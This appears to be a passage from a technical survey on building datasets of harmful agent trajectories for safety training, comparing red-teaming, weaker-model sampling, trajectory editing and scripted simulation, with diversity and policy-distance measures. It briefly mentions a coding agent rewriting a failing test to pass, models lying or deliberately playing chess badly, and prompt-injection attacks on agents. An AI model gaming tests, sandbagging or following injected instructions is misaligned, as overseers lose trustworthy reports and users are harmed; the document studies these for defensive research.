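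The developer also has to measure the right kind of misconduct. Cheating, for example, is a poor proxy for catastrophic behavior. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes has cheated, but the user can restore the test and may have lost only some time. This would probably count as procedural deviation or misleading information, with functional harm, on ATBench's axes. A model that cheated in most of its runs might still rarely pay the wrong supplier or delete a company's files.

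In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to the harms that matter here. They cut off recorded agent runs at a risky decision and had 20 models produce the next thought and action. In some versions of a situation, the agent could fulfil the request safely. In others, fulfilling it directly would cause the harm, so the agent had to do something else, such as warn the user or suggest an alternative. The table shows how often the next action was unsafe.

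| Models | Safe fulfilment possible | No safe fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

In this test, switching from frontier to open-weight models raised the unsafe rate by a factor of two to three, while removing the safe way to fulfil the request raised it by a factor of about four to five. This suggests that a developer who needs more negative examples should change the tasks before looking for a worse agent.

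When there was no safe way to fulfil a request, frontier models most often proposed an alternative, while open-weight models were more likely to go ahead with it. If this pattern holds more generally, sampling from weaker models will produce many unconfirmed actions and much flawed planning. With ordinary tasks and no attacker, most of these failures would share one risk source, the agent's own faulty reasoning.

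Harms that take skill are likely to be rarer. A model that can't write working software won't write much working malware, and one that can't navigate a phone app may never reach the transfer screen. The developer can get around this by choosing a capable model with little safety training. Poor capability therefore supplies examples of careless mistakes, while weak safety training supplies examples of willing and competent misuse.

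It is also hard to tell which categories a batch of a weaker model's failures contains, because the failures come without labels, whereas a red team at least knows what it was trying to cause. Language models are unreliable at adding these labels. None of the four that Li and colleagues compared category by category identified psychological harm more than 16% of the time.

The AURA-Eval rates above show that the choice of model and situation can greatly change the number of failures supplied. Because the rates are not broken down by ATBench's categories, they do not show for which of the ten harms a weaker model would supply no examples.

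### Edits inherit their starting material

A method that edits harmless plans can choose the harm in advance. AuraGen, for example, draws a risk category for each plan before editing it. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 samples this way, split about evenly among four kinds of edit. The plans have a median of 9 actions and a maximum of about 48.

That even split is by type of edit, not by type of harm. A collection could contain equal numbers of single-step edits, multi-step edits, diversions and disguised detours even if every example leaked a password. Pre-Exec Bench, the test set that accompanies AuraGen, has a similar limitation. It contains 671 risky plans, and human reviewers removed near-duplicates and balanced the four kinds of edit. Its scenarios build on those of Agent-SafetyBench, so its range of situations depends largely on that older benchmark.

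AuraGen's method probably leaves most risk-source categories empty. The user's request stays harmless, and a plan contains no tool replies, so it can't include a web page with a hidden instruction or corrupted tool output. Under ATBench's rule of labelling the earliest cause, almost every edited plan would count as the agent's own failure, which is one of eight risk sources. In the supplier payment example, a plan can list "look up the account holder" and then "pay €18,400", but it can't include the most important clue, which is that the lookup returned the wrong name.

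This is a limit of editing plans. In a full trajectory, a developer can also change a tool's reply, a document or the user's request, and so place the risk in any of the eight sources.

The starting run also affects which harms an edit can produce. A plan for booking a flight already contains a payment and personal details, so an edit can introduce financial or privacy harm more naturally than it could in a plan for checking the weather. AuraGen can cut off the weather plan and continue it with a theft, but the theft then has little to do with the agent's task. Starting from runs that already involve money will probably yield more examples of financial harm.

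AURA-Eval edits the situation and leaves the decision to the model under test. Shang and colleagues started from 157 trajectories in R-Judge, an older benchmark, and chose only those in which nobody was attacking the agent. The starting trajectories come from five domains:

| Domain | Starting trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 48 | 31% |
| Application | 39 | 25% |
| Internet-connected devices | 30 | 19% |
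| Web | 23 | 15% |
| Finance | 17 | 11% |

From these, they made 1,249 test items, or about eight per starting trajectory. The edits add items but no new domains. If the finance cases were edited an average number of times, they would account for about 135 items, all based on the same 17 situations. The domain counts also cannot show which harms on ATBench's harm axis are covered, because a finance task can leak private data and a programming task can lose money.

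AURA-Eval's edits are more useful for severity, which ATBench's axes leave out. Six of them change how bad an outcome would be or how hard it would be to prevent:

- the harm in the action itself, such as the amount of money sent;
- the number of people or things affected;
- the vulnerability of whoever or whatever is affected;
- how much else depends on it;
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect;
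- whether anyone can undo the result.

In one case, the user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The edit changes what the computer is running from video-editing software to an intensive-care monitor. The request and the agent's tools stay the same, but the shutdown could now kill someone. A panel of three model judges checked whether each edit had changed only the intended feature. A developer could edit a small supplier payment scenario in the same way by raising the amount to €18,400, removing the bank's confirmation step or making the transfer irreversible.

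Some edits also produce more failures than others. Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. Changing the number of people or things affected also led to particularly high unsafe rates. A developer who kept only the failures would therefore have a larger share of cases with missing oversight and large scale than the full set of edited cases contains.

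### Scripts mostly contain the failure they requested

Scripted simulation gives the developer the most control over which categories to attempt. *AgentDoG* draws one category from each axis independently, so a rare harm can receive as many requests as a common one. If half of the roughly 52,000 trajectories that passed its checks were unsafe, and the pass rate was the same for every combination of categories, there would be about 26,000 unsafe trajectories, or about 23 for each of the 1,120 combinations. The 1,555 unsafe trajectories in ShieldAgent-Bench would average fewer than two per combination, even if attacks could reach every combination.

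Equal pass rates are unlikely, however, because independent draws can produce awkward combinations, such as a malicious user, a wasteful search and psychological harm in one story. The planner has to fit these together, and a strained story seems more likely to fail the later checks. *AgentDoG* attributes small imbalances in its benchmark to this kind of filtering. According to *AgentDoG 1.5*, a few frequent patterns would dominate training on its raw data, so its pipeline removes some examples from overrepresented categories and keeps rare examples that have clear evidence for their labels.

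The categories in ATBench appear well filled. For malicious user instructions, Li and colleagues report accuracies of 73.8% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Qwen3.5-397B. These figures are consistent with a category of 61 trajectories, of which GPT-5.4 classified 45 correctly and Qwen3.5-397B 51. Sixty-one is 12% of the 497 unsafe trajectories, close to the one-eighth expected from an even spread over eight sources.

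A pool of examples with good coverage can lose it when a subset is selected for training. *AgentDoG 1.5*'s full pool covers 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms, which make 3,465 combinations. The project trained its guard on only about 1,000 examples, selected because their training signal best matched the desired behaviour. Even if all of them were unsafe, they could fill at most 29% of the combinations. A smaller set may train a better guard, but a developer who reused it to train a policy could not assume it had the full pool's coverage.

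A generated trajectory may not match its requested label, so the trajectory itself has to show the failure. *AgentDoG* checks that the risk enters through the intended channel, the agent fails in the intended way, and the outcome matches the intended harm. In unsafe trajectories, the steps after the risk appears must contain visible evidence that the agent went wrong, such as acting on contaminated information without verifying it.

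In ATBench's human audit, reviewers changed only 4 of the 500 trajectories originally labelled unsafe to safe, so nearly all the scripts produced a failure of some kind. The scripts seem noticeably less reliable at producing the specific type of failure requested, since reviewers revised at least one category label on about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories.

In another experiment with a similar result, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 new trajectories from the same generator. Its accuracy at naming ATBench's failure modes rose from 3% to 12%, while random guessing among the 14 categories would score 7%. Human annotators did far better, so the requested failure is often visible to a trained reader. The model's low score may reflect its own limits more than missing evidence in the text. Still, the result suggests that developers should have people check a sample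 from each category before counting that category as filled.

The most serious gap in scripted data is that it misses any risk its taxonomy doesn't list. *AgentDoG 1.5* adds seven risk sources to the original eight, including contaminated memory, so data that covered every original source would cover only 8 of the 15, or 53%. Red teams can find harms that no one has categorized yet. Chen and colleagues, for example, collected attacks on an agent's memory in 2025, before the scripted taxonomy had a category for them.

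### The four sources on one taxonomy

None of the works discussed in this section compares all four sources on one taxonomy, though such a study may exist elsewhere. AURA-Eval comes closest to combining two of them, since it runs models of different strengths on edited situations, but it does not compare the results with scripted trajectories or a red team's successes.

Judging sources by ATBench's axes also favours scripted simulation, because the generator uses the same list to decide what to write. Red-teaming would look complete if judged by ShieldAgent-Bench's seven categories. A fair comparison would give each source the same budget and target categories, and have annotators label the trajectories without knowing where they came from. It would also need to publish failed attempts as well as successes, because an empty category could mean either that the method failed or that nobody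 tried.

In the table below, "measured" means someone has labelled trajectories from the source on that axis. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the developers produced the data, and "unknown" means the evidence above is not enough to tell.

| Source of negatives | Risk source (8 categories) | Failure mode (14 categories) | Harm (10 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team elicitation | **Inferred:** strong on planted content; weak on the agent's unprompted mistakes | **Inferred:** about six in ShieldAgent-Bench; MobileGrail's test misses failures that exist only in the agent's answer | **Inferred:** depends on the apps or websites; physical harm is possible in MobileGrail; counts unknown |
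| Weaker-model sampling | **Inferred:** mostly the agent's own failures when tasks are ordinary | **Inferred:** many unconfirmed actions; few failures that require skill, unless the model is capable | **Unknown** |
| Trajectory editing | **Inferred:** almost entirely the agent's own failures in edited plans; wider if the developer edits full trajectories | **Unknown:** AuraGen's even split is over kinds of edit | **Unknown:** AURA-Eval's published counts are for domains |
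| Scripted simulation | **Measured:** all 8 present in ATBench | **Measured:** all 14 present, but with the least reliable labels | **Measured:** all 10 present, with no record of severity |

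## Diversity within a category

A policy can learn very little from a category even when it has many examples. Suppose a data-loss category holds a hundred negative examples that differ only in the user's wording. In each, a user asks the agent to clear out old records, and the agent drops the live customer table without a backup. The category meets any minimum of up to a hundred examples, but a policy trained on it might learn only to avoid dropping tables when asked to tidy up. It could still destroy the same data by overwriting the table with an old copy.

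Conversely, a collection could contain one negative for each of ATBench's ten harms but use the same template for all of them: the user sets an ordinary task, and the agent opens a document, finds a claim that a manager has approved an extra step, and takes that step. A policy could avoid all ten harms by distrusting claims of approval, but this would not prevent the €18,400 supplier payment, where the only warning is a name that doesn't match.

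*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) splits diversity into variety (how many categories a dataset has), balance (how evenly the examples fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). Coverage counts and entropy measure variety and balance. The ten templated harms score perfectly on both but have low disparity. The database deletions lack even variety if each distinct way of losing data counts as a category, because they all lose data in the same way.

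### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure of how many effectively different items a collection contains. It starts from a similarity function, which gives 1 to an identical pair and 0 to a pair with nothing in common. For n trajectories, the similarities form an n × n matrix K. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n add up to 1, and each is the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is

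Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose a collection has two identical trajectories and one unrelated one. Then

K/3 = [1/3, 1/3, 0; 1/3, 1/3, 0; 0, 0, 1/3]

The identical pair contributes one eigenvalue of 2/3, the third trajectory contributes 1/3, and the remaining eigenvalue is 0. The entropy is −(2/3)ln(2/3) − (1/3)ln(1/3) ≈ 0.64, so the Vendi score is e^0.64 ≈ 1.9. This is slightly below 2 because the two kinds of trajectory are not equally common. The score would be 3 if all three trajectories were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. When every pair is either identical or unrelated, as here, the Vendi score equals the effective number of categories used for coverage, but it can also account for partial similarity.

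Partial similarity also makes Vendi scores hard to compare. Suppose a similarity function gives every pair among the hundred database deletions a similarity of 0.9. One eigenvalue is 0.901, the other 99 are 0.001 each, and the score is 2.2, which seems about right for one case reworded a hundred times. If a different function gives every pair 0.5, the same trajectories score 19. With a thousand rewordings at 0.5, the score rises to 63, although the extra rewordings add no new way to lose data. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only between collections of the same size, under the same similarity function.

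*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that give more or less weight to common cases. The score that weights them most heavily is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. At a similarity of 0.5, it is 2.0 for both the hundred rewordings and the thousand. But rare cases barely affect it, so a developer would probably want to report the original score too.

The score also has to be calculated separately for each category. Friedman and Dieng prove that if several groups have nothing in common, the overall score depends only on the groups' sizes and their own scores. For ten equal groups, it is ten times the geometric mean of the ten scores. If nine categories each repeat a single case and the tenth has an effective hundred cases, the overall score is 10 × 100^0.1 ≈ 16. A reader couldn't tell from that total that nine of the ten categories are nearly worthless.

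Many developers use the average distance between pairs instead. This average levels off quickly. With two, four and eight equally common kinds of case, it is about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. Su and colleagues compared 21 measures based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning or style). They built datasets of 10,000 items, changed one component of diversity in five steps while holding the other two fixed, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several measures beat average distance on all three components. Graph Entropy, which links the items into a graph and measures its structure, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect, and the measures did worse on Wikipedia text than on simulated points, which suggests that templated harms may be hard to catch automatically.

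### What should count as similar

An embedding of a whole trajectory mostly reflects its subject. One agent might tidy a clinic's appointment records while another cleans up a game studio's player accounts, and both might list the tables and then drop the live one without a backup. The two runs contain the same mistake, but an embedding may place them far apart because almost every other word differs. The harmful call may be a dozen words in a record of several thousand, so it has little influence on the embedding.

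Comparing the tool calls avoids this. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, a framework for checking synthetic agent data, convert it into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance) / (length of the longer sequence)

For example, one agent might read an invoice, look up the account and pay, while another opens an email first and then takes the same three steps. The distance between the two runs is 1, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The clinic and game-studio runs have a similarity of 1 if their tools have the same names.

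If this measure compares only tool names, it cannot distinguish dropping a test table from dropping a live one, because the calls differ in their arguments. Every substitution also counts equally, so replacing "ask the user" with "send payment" in a ten-call run leaves a similarity of 0.9. The ten templated harms would score as entirely different from each other, since paying an invoice and unlocking a door use different tools. To detect the shared template, the developer would have to replace the tool names with general roles, such as "read a document" and "take an irreversible action", before comparing.

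This similarity function can also produce negative eigenvalues, which Friedman and Dieng require that it never do. With two tools, a and b, the five runs a, b, ab, ba and aa are enough to produce one. The formula then includes the logarithm of a negative number, so the software has to correct or discard the value, and a developer who reports such a score should explain how this was done.

To measure attribute entropy, the developer chooses attributes that ought to vary, and a person or a model assigns each trajectory to one combination of values. For database deletions, the attributes might be the reason for the request, the way the data disappears and the warning the agent missed. Attribute entropy is H, the entropy used for coverage, calculated over these combinations instead of categories, and e^H is the effective number of combinations. The hundred rewordings all share one combination,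 so their entropy would be 0 no matter how much their embeddings differed. However, attribute entropy measures only the differences someone thought to list.

### How the measures respond to damaged data

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested these measures by treating three existing benchmarks as real data and damaging them in controlled ways. T1 has 225 conversations in which an assistant recommends tourist attractions. BFCL, part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, supplied 200 multi-turn tasks such as file operations and travel booking. ACP supplied 260 planning questions with no tool calls.

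They made the synthetic versions in five ways:

- *Blank filling* hides a share of the words in the requests and has a model fill the gaps.
- *Oversampling* replaces part of the dataset with copies of one conversation.
- *In-context generation* has a model write new conversations after seeing between zero and five examples.
- *Invalidation* swaps in tool calls or answers that don't fulfil the request.
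- The last method uses NVIDIA NeMo, a commercial data generator, with several models and levels of randomness.

In the first three, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote new tool calls to match the new requests. The table shows some results for T1, where the attributes were city and attraction type.

| Version of T1 | Vendi, requests and replies | Vendi, tool calls | Attribute entropy | Effective combinations |
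|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 2.9 | 4.26 | 71 |
| Half the words masked | 14.9 | 12.4 | 4.22 | 68 |
| 90% of the words masked | 25.0 | 15.3 | 2.55 | 13 |
| Generated with no examples | 21.8 | 10.3 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Generated with five random examples | 10.4 | 6.5 | 4.31 | 74 |
| One conversation fills half the set | 4.8 | 6.5 | 2.66 | 14 |
| One conversation fills the whole set | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0 | 1 |

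Wang and colleagues describe blank filling as making the data more diverse. The Vendi scores support this, but the attribute entropy does not. With 90% of the words masked, the text Vendi score was two and a half times the original, while the effective number of city and attraction combinations had fallen from 71 to 13. The model was probably filling the gaps with the same few places in increasingly varied wording. Generation without examples also had a high text Vendi score, but barely two effective combinations. A developer who picked a generator by its Vendi score would have preferred that version to the one made with five random examples, which kept the full range of places.

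The scores in the tool-call column also depend on which model wrote the calls. A set made of one conversation copied throughout scored 5.6, nearly twice the score of the 225 originals, because the Llama model did not answer the same request the same way each time. A control version with no duplicates scored 6.7, so part of the apparent gain under blank filling came from changing the model that wrote the calls. A developer who mixes negatives from different agents could easily mistake the agents' habits for different kinds of failure.

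The pattern also changed with the dataset. BFCL's original tool calls scored 114 and its text scored 22, the reverse of the order in T1. When Wang and colleagues masked 90% of BFCL's words, the text score rose to 38 and the tool-call score fell to 66. The Vendi score reported for ACP stayed at 10.8 at every level of masking up to 90%. Duplication was easier to detect because it lowered the text scores for T1 and BFCL, and the score for ACP, to 1.0.

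None of these scores measures whether a trajectory makes sense. In a case study, Wang and colleagues removed most of the conversations for half of the attraction types, which cut a combined diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. Swapping keywords in the remaining requests raised it to 0.65, but the share of valid examples fell from 100% to 82%, because a user who now asked about sport might still get the reply "Do you prefer museums or concerts?" Writing new conversations with GPT-4o-mini instead raised diversity to 0.70, and 99% of the examples were valid. Swapping keywords in the supplier payment example would cause the same problem. Changing "invoice" to "prescription" would appear to create a new harm, but the trajectory would no longer make sense because a pharmacist would be checking bank details.

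Wang and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, and their framework adds fidelity measures that need real trajectories for comparison. The experiments show how the measures change when data is damaged in known ways. Because all three benchmarks contain ordinary tasks, the experiments don't show how much diversity a policy needs to avoid a catastrophe.

### What dataset builders do about it

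ATBench gets most of its variety from tools. Li and colleagues collected 2,084 tools from public services, earlier research datasets and their own simulations, and removed near-duplicates. ATBench's 1,000 trajectories use 1,954 of these, compared with 148 tools in R-Judge's 564 cases. The generator can therefore produce the same combination of source, failure and harm with different tools and tasks.

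However, a tool count is weak evidence that the mistakes differ. An agent that pays the wrong supplier through one payment service and the wrong landlord through another has made the same kind of mistake with two tools. The same model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, also wrote all the trajectories, so similar plots and phrasing may recur throughout the set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that diversity without structural checks can produce "templated or implausible data", which is one reason they added filters and a human audit.

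*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard-model project at Ant Group, instead varied the model that wrote the examples. It gave 74 open-source models the definitions of 185 kinds of risk, for up to 13,690 combinations. Each model wrote pairs of texts, one harmful and one harmless but similar on the surface. The harmful texts then served as seeds for a second round of generation. After removing near-duplicates, the pipeline kept about 1,000 examples per risk, balanced across the models, which works out at 13 or 14 from each model.

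The pipeline also translated every English example into Chinese and one other language. Before the last filters, roughly two-thirds of the examples were therefore translations, which help a guard handle more languages but add no new attacks. The data consist of single requests and responses, so they contain no sequences of tool calls. None of the project's three ablation experiments tests the effect of using 74 models. The closest comparison is between first-round data alone and both rounds together. The second round nearly doubled the number of query examples, but it raised the largest guard's F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) only from 96.7 to 97.0 on the project's own query test and from 90.2 to 91.3 on queries adapted from other benchmarks.

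### Whether diversity pays

The best evidence that diversity helps comes from ordinary tool use. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset one example at a time. A model generated several candidates, a filter removed the invalid ones, and the procedure kept those that added most to the dataset's diversity. The researchers then trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on 1,793 of these examples and on samples of the same size from two established datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. On a single-turn part of BFCL, accuracy was 85.2% with the diversified data, 77.8% with ToolACE and 77.1% with APIGen.

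That is a large gain for so few examples, but the three datasets came from different pipelines, so diversity may not explain all of it. The diversified model also did worse than the other two on a test that matters for safety. When none of the available tools suited the request and the right response was to call nothing, it scored 92.9%, compared with 95.4% and 97.5% for the others.

Greenstein and colleagues also found that diversifying the arguments of every call in a multi-call example produced too many implausible combinations, so they diversified one call and had a model fill in the rest to match. A developer varying the supplier payment could do the same by choosing an unusual currency or sector, then making the invoice, the amount and the bank's reply fit it.

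Li and colleagues trained a small guard model on 2,000 new trajectories, and the improvement carried over to R-Judge, a benchmark built from real agent records, where the model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Because there was no comparison group trained on 2,000 repetitive trajectories, the result does not show that variety caused the gain.

Results for lie detectors are more pessimistic. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working through the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes with two Anthropic researchers as co-authors, published *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* in August 2026. They got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, such as pretending to be bad at chess or agreeing with a user's mistake. They then trained Gemma 3 models to recognize lies, using half of the lie types and holding back the rest. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores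 a random lie above a random truthful answer, so guessing gives 0.5. On the lie types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On unseen types, it stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model.

Combining more lie datasets did not improve detection of the unseen types. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Detection tended to transfer between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do an ASCII task also caught models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that other safety classifiers may have the same limit, and that a harm detector could miss new types of harm.

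If so, a guard trained on both of the flawed collections above would learn to recognize dropped tables and claims of approval, and little else. But the evidence is indirect. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believed, and about a quarter of the study's labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them, whereas a payment to the wrong account leaves a record. The detectors may also have had to judge something they could not observe, such as why a model chose its answer, while the mismatched name is in the trajectory. Finally, detectors and guards never have to act, so the study is less direct evidence about agents, which do.

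The study also held out whole types of lie, so it mainly tests whether covering some categories helps with others. Diversity within a category is supposed to help with new cases of a familiar type, and results there were better. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy did reasonably well on others.

None of these works tests the claim directly on catastrophic negatives. A direct test would train one policy on a hundred rewordings of the dropped table and an identical policy on a hundred different ways of losing data, with severity and the policy's initial chance of making each mistake matched as closely as possible. It would then evaluate both policies on new tasks, some involving deletion and others involving money. If the second policy did better only on the deletion tasks, variety within categories would be worth adding, but the training set would still need examples from the missing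 categories.

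## Distance from the trained policy's own actions

Policy distance is how improbable a negative example's actions are under the trained policy in the same situation. A collection could contain a hundred different ways of losing a company's data and still be far from the policy, if the policy would not try any of them even once in a billion runs. A developer who can run the policy can calculate this distance without waiting for a catastrophe. One pass of the policy over the history and the harmful action gives the probability it assigned to each token of the action.

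### The probability of one harmful action

A language model writes an action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an action a of L tokens that follows a history h,

ln π(a | h) = Σ ln π(aₖ | h, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

The simplest measure of policy distance is −ln π(a | h), the negative log-probability, in nats, that the policy assigns to action a given the history h. Suppose a 12-token command deletes a live database. If the log-probability averages −4 nats per token, the total is −48 and the command's probability is e⁻⁴⁸, or about 1.4 in 10²¹. If it averages −0.2 nats per token, the total is −2.4 and the probability is about 0.09, so the policy would issue exactly that command about once in every eleven times it reached that point.

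A long action has a low total probability even when each token is likely. For example, a 24-token command with a log-probability of −0.2 nats per token has a probability of 0.008. The length-normalised form, −ln π(a | h) / L, where L is the number of tokens, corrects for this and gives 0.2 for both commands.

However, an average can hide a single very improbable token. In the supplier example, suppose the payment call also has 12 tokens. The token that selects the payment tool, where the policy would normally ask the user, scores −9, and the other eleven score −0.01 each. The average distance is only 0.76 nats per token, but the probability of the call is about 1 in 9,000, almost entirely because of the decision to pay. A badly formatted payment could have the same average with the improbability spread evenly over its tokens. It therefore makes sense to record the least likely token as well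 as the average.

An action's measured distance from the policy also depends on the history before it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied small Qwen models that answer questions with a search engine. On 50 training questions, the models assigned lower probabilities to their own responses as the number of search rounds grew. The researchers attribute this to text from outside the model building up in the history. A payment at step nine could therefore look more distant than the same payment at step two only because more outside text precedes it.

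A likelihood ratio removes much of this effect by comparing the harmful action a⁻ with the policy's own action a* after the same history:

ln π(a* | h) − ln π(a⁻ | h)

The ratio of the two actions' probabilities works well when both are tool calls, but not when one is free text. A 30-token question to the user at −0.7 nats per token totals −21, while the payment call totals about −9. The ratio would make the payment look more than 100,000 times likelier than the question, even if the policy almost always asks. A question can be worded in far more ways than a payment call, so the developer should compare the overall probability of asking with that of paying, rather than the probabilities of two particular strings.

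### Many commands, one outcome

The same problem affects the harmful side. An agent can lose a database by dropping it, deleting its rows, overwriting it with an old backup or wiping the disk, and each method has many spellings. The chance of the event is the sum over all of them:

p(h) = Σ π(a | h), over every action a that causes the harm

Suppose the policy would lose the database in 1 of 100,000 runs from this point. The command's probability of 1.4 in 10²¹ then understates the risk by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵. A single other 12-token command, averaging −0.96 nats per token, would be enough to account for the whole risk.

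The distance of any harmful action therefore splits exactly into two parts:

−ln π(a | h) = −ln p(h) − ln π(a | h, harm)

The term −ln p(h) measures how rare the harm is, and the other term measures how unusual this way of causing it is, given that the policy causes it. For the distant command, 11.5 of the 48 nats come from the rarity of the harm and 36.5 from the choice of command. A more natural command could remove most of the 36.5 nats, but the 11.5 would remain as long as the policy is that unlikely to cause the harm in that situation.

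No one can list every harmful action, so p(h) has to be estimated. Adding up the probabilities of the variants someone has thought of gives a lower bound. Another way is to sample actions from the policy and sort them by effect, but estimating the probability of rare actions this way takes a very large number of samples. A LessWrong post on training models to admit their mistakes, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on every question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to estimate how strongly the model believed each answer. Wrong answers that the model never gave counted as off-policy, though ten samples cannot distinguish an occasional mistake from a one-in-a-billion one.

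### Comparing whole sets of actions

Other measures compare all the negatives at once. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, uses total variation to compare a model's own answers with the fixed answers in a dataset. If q(a | h) is the dataset's distribution of actions after history h, then

TV = ½ Σ |π(a | h) − q(a | h)|, averaged over histories

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Both distributions use the same histories, so TV measures only the difference between their actions. Razeghi shows that the average harm of the dataset's actions can differ from that of the model's own actions by at most 2 × TV × the largest possible harm score.

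TV is nearly useless for catastrophic negatives, though. If every example is harmful and the policy causes harm with probability p, TV is at least 1 − p. If p is 1 in 100,000, TV is at least 0.99999, whether the negatives are perfect copies of the policy's own failures or commands it would never write.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more informative:

KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(a | h) ln [q(a | h) / π(a | h)]

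When all the negatives (q) are harmful, their KL divergence from the policy (π), KL(q ‖ π), equals −ln p(h) plus their KL divergence from the policy's own harmful actions, where p(h) is the probability that the policy takes a harmful action. The second term is zero only if the negatives have the same mix of commands as the policy's failures. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ q), is infinite because the policy also takes safe actions, which the set never contains.

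A developer who can't obtain the policy's probabilities can train a classifier to distinguish the policy's actions from the synthetic negatives. With equal numbers of each and the same histories, the best achievable accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two action distributions. Because the policy rarely acts harmfully, the classifier would score almost 100% just by recognising harm. A fairer test would compare the negatives with the policy's own harmful actions, if it has any, or compare the harmless steps that precede the harm with the policy's own steps. Even then, the classifier could identify the source from a formatting difference as small as a stray space in the tool calls.

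The policy itself might serve as the classifier. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models whether someone had inserted text into their earlier turns. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told models there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of their answer, and asked them to look for unnatural phrasing or an abrupt change of style. It concludes that models trained to be assistants recognise their own text and react to it. If this also holds for tool calls, an inserted payment could change the policy's behaviour at every later step.

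### Strange situations and foreign actions

All of these measures take the history as given, but the policy might never meet that history. The probability of a whole trajectory is

P = ρ(x) · Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · T(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where ρ(x) is the frequency of the user's request and T is the chance that the tools give reply oₜ. *Action distance* is the improbability of the harmful action after its history. *Situation distance* is the improbability of the history itself, or −ln D(h), where D(h) is how often the policy meets situation h in use. The developer can calculate how likely the policy was to make the earlier calls, but rarely knows how often a real supplier's invoice carries the wrong bank details.

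*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) relies on the same distinction when it trains a student model to imitate a safer teacher model. When the student writes the text, the teacher corrects it at points the student actually reaches, whereas training on the teacher's text covers only situations the teacher reaches.

| Source of negatives | Situation | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team elicitation, attacking a copy of the policy | Unusual, because of the attack | The policy's own |
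| Trajectory editing, starting from the policy's own run | The policy's own, up to the edit | Foreign |
| Weaker-model sampling | Familiar at first, then increasingly foreign | Often foreign |
| Scripted simulation | Often foreign | Often foreign |

These placements depend on details of the method. If an attack raises the probability of the bad payment from 1 in 100,000 to 30%, the payment is close to the policy as long as the attack stays in the record. Deleting the attack before training would add about 10 nats to the action distance. If the red team attacked a different model, the action may also be far from the trained policy.

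An edit can also make an action unlikely under the policy without changing the action itself. Suppose the policy pays with probability 0.95 when the names match. If an edit changes only the name in the tool's reply, the payment call stays the same, but the probability that the policy would make it might fall to 1 in 100,000. Everything after the payment then follows a history that the policy would rarely produce.

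A weaker model starts with the same request and tools as the trained policy, so the situations it reaches drift gradually from those the policy would reach. If the policy had an 80% chance of making the same call as the weaker model at each step, it would have a 13% chance of making the same nine calls.

Scripted trajectories can differ from the trained policy's own behavior from the first action. Jiang and colleagues filtered out scripted trajectories with inconsistent tool use, invalid action sequences or unsupported labels, along with near-duplicates. None of these filters measures how probable the actions are under a particular policy, which is reasonable for data meant to train a guard. If the policy wrote the scripts itself, the wording would be closer to its own, but the harmful decision might be no more probable. The policy would choose a harmful payment, for example, because it was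 instructed to, and the history used in training omits that instruction.

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, avoid both kinds of distance by letting the current policy attempt tasks and collecting the runs that fail. They repeat this in each round because failures typical of the old policy may be unlikely under the new one. Their models failed often enough to supply this data. Before training, 81% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method would yield very little data from a policy that almost never fails.

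No paper appears to have measured these probabilities for agent negatives from the four sources, so the table is based on how each method works. The LessWrong post comes closest, but it compares wrong answers to exam questions. A fairly small experiment could fill this gap by running negatives of the same harm from each source through one policy and reporting the probability of each harmful action and of the calls leading up to it.

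### What a distant negative does in training

Suppose a harmful action a⁻ earns a reward of −1 and every other action earns 0. The expected reward is −π(a⁻ | h), and training follows its gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the reward fastest:

∇(−π(a⁻ | h)) = −π(a⁻ | h) · ∇ ln π(a⁻ | h)

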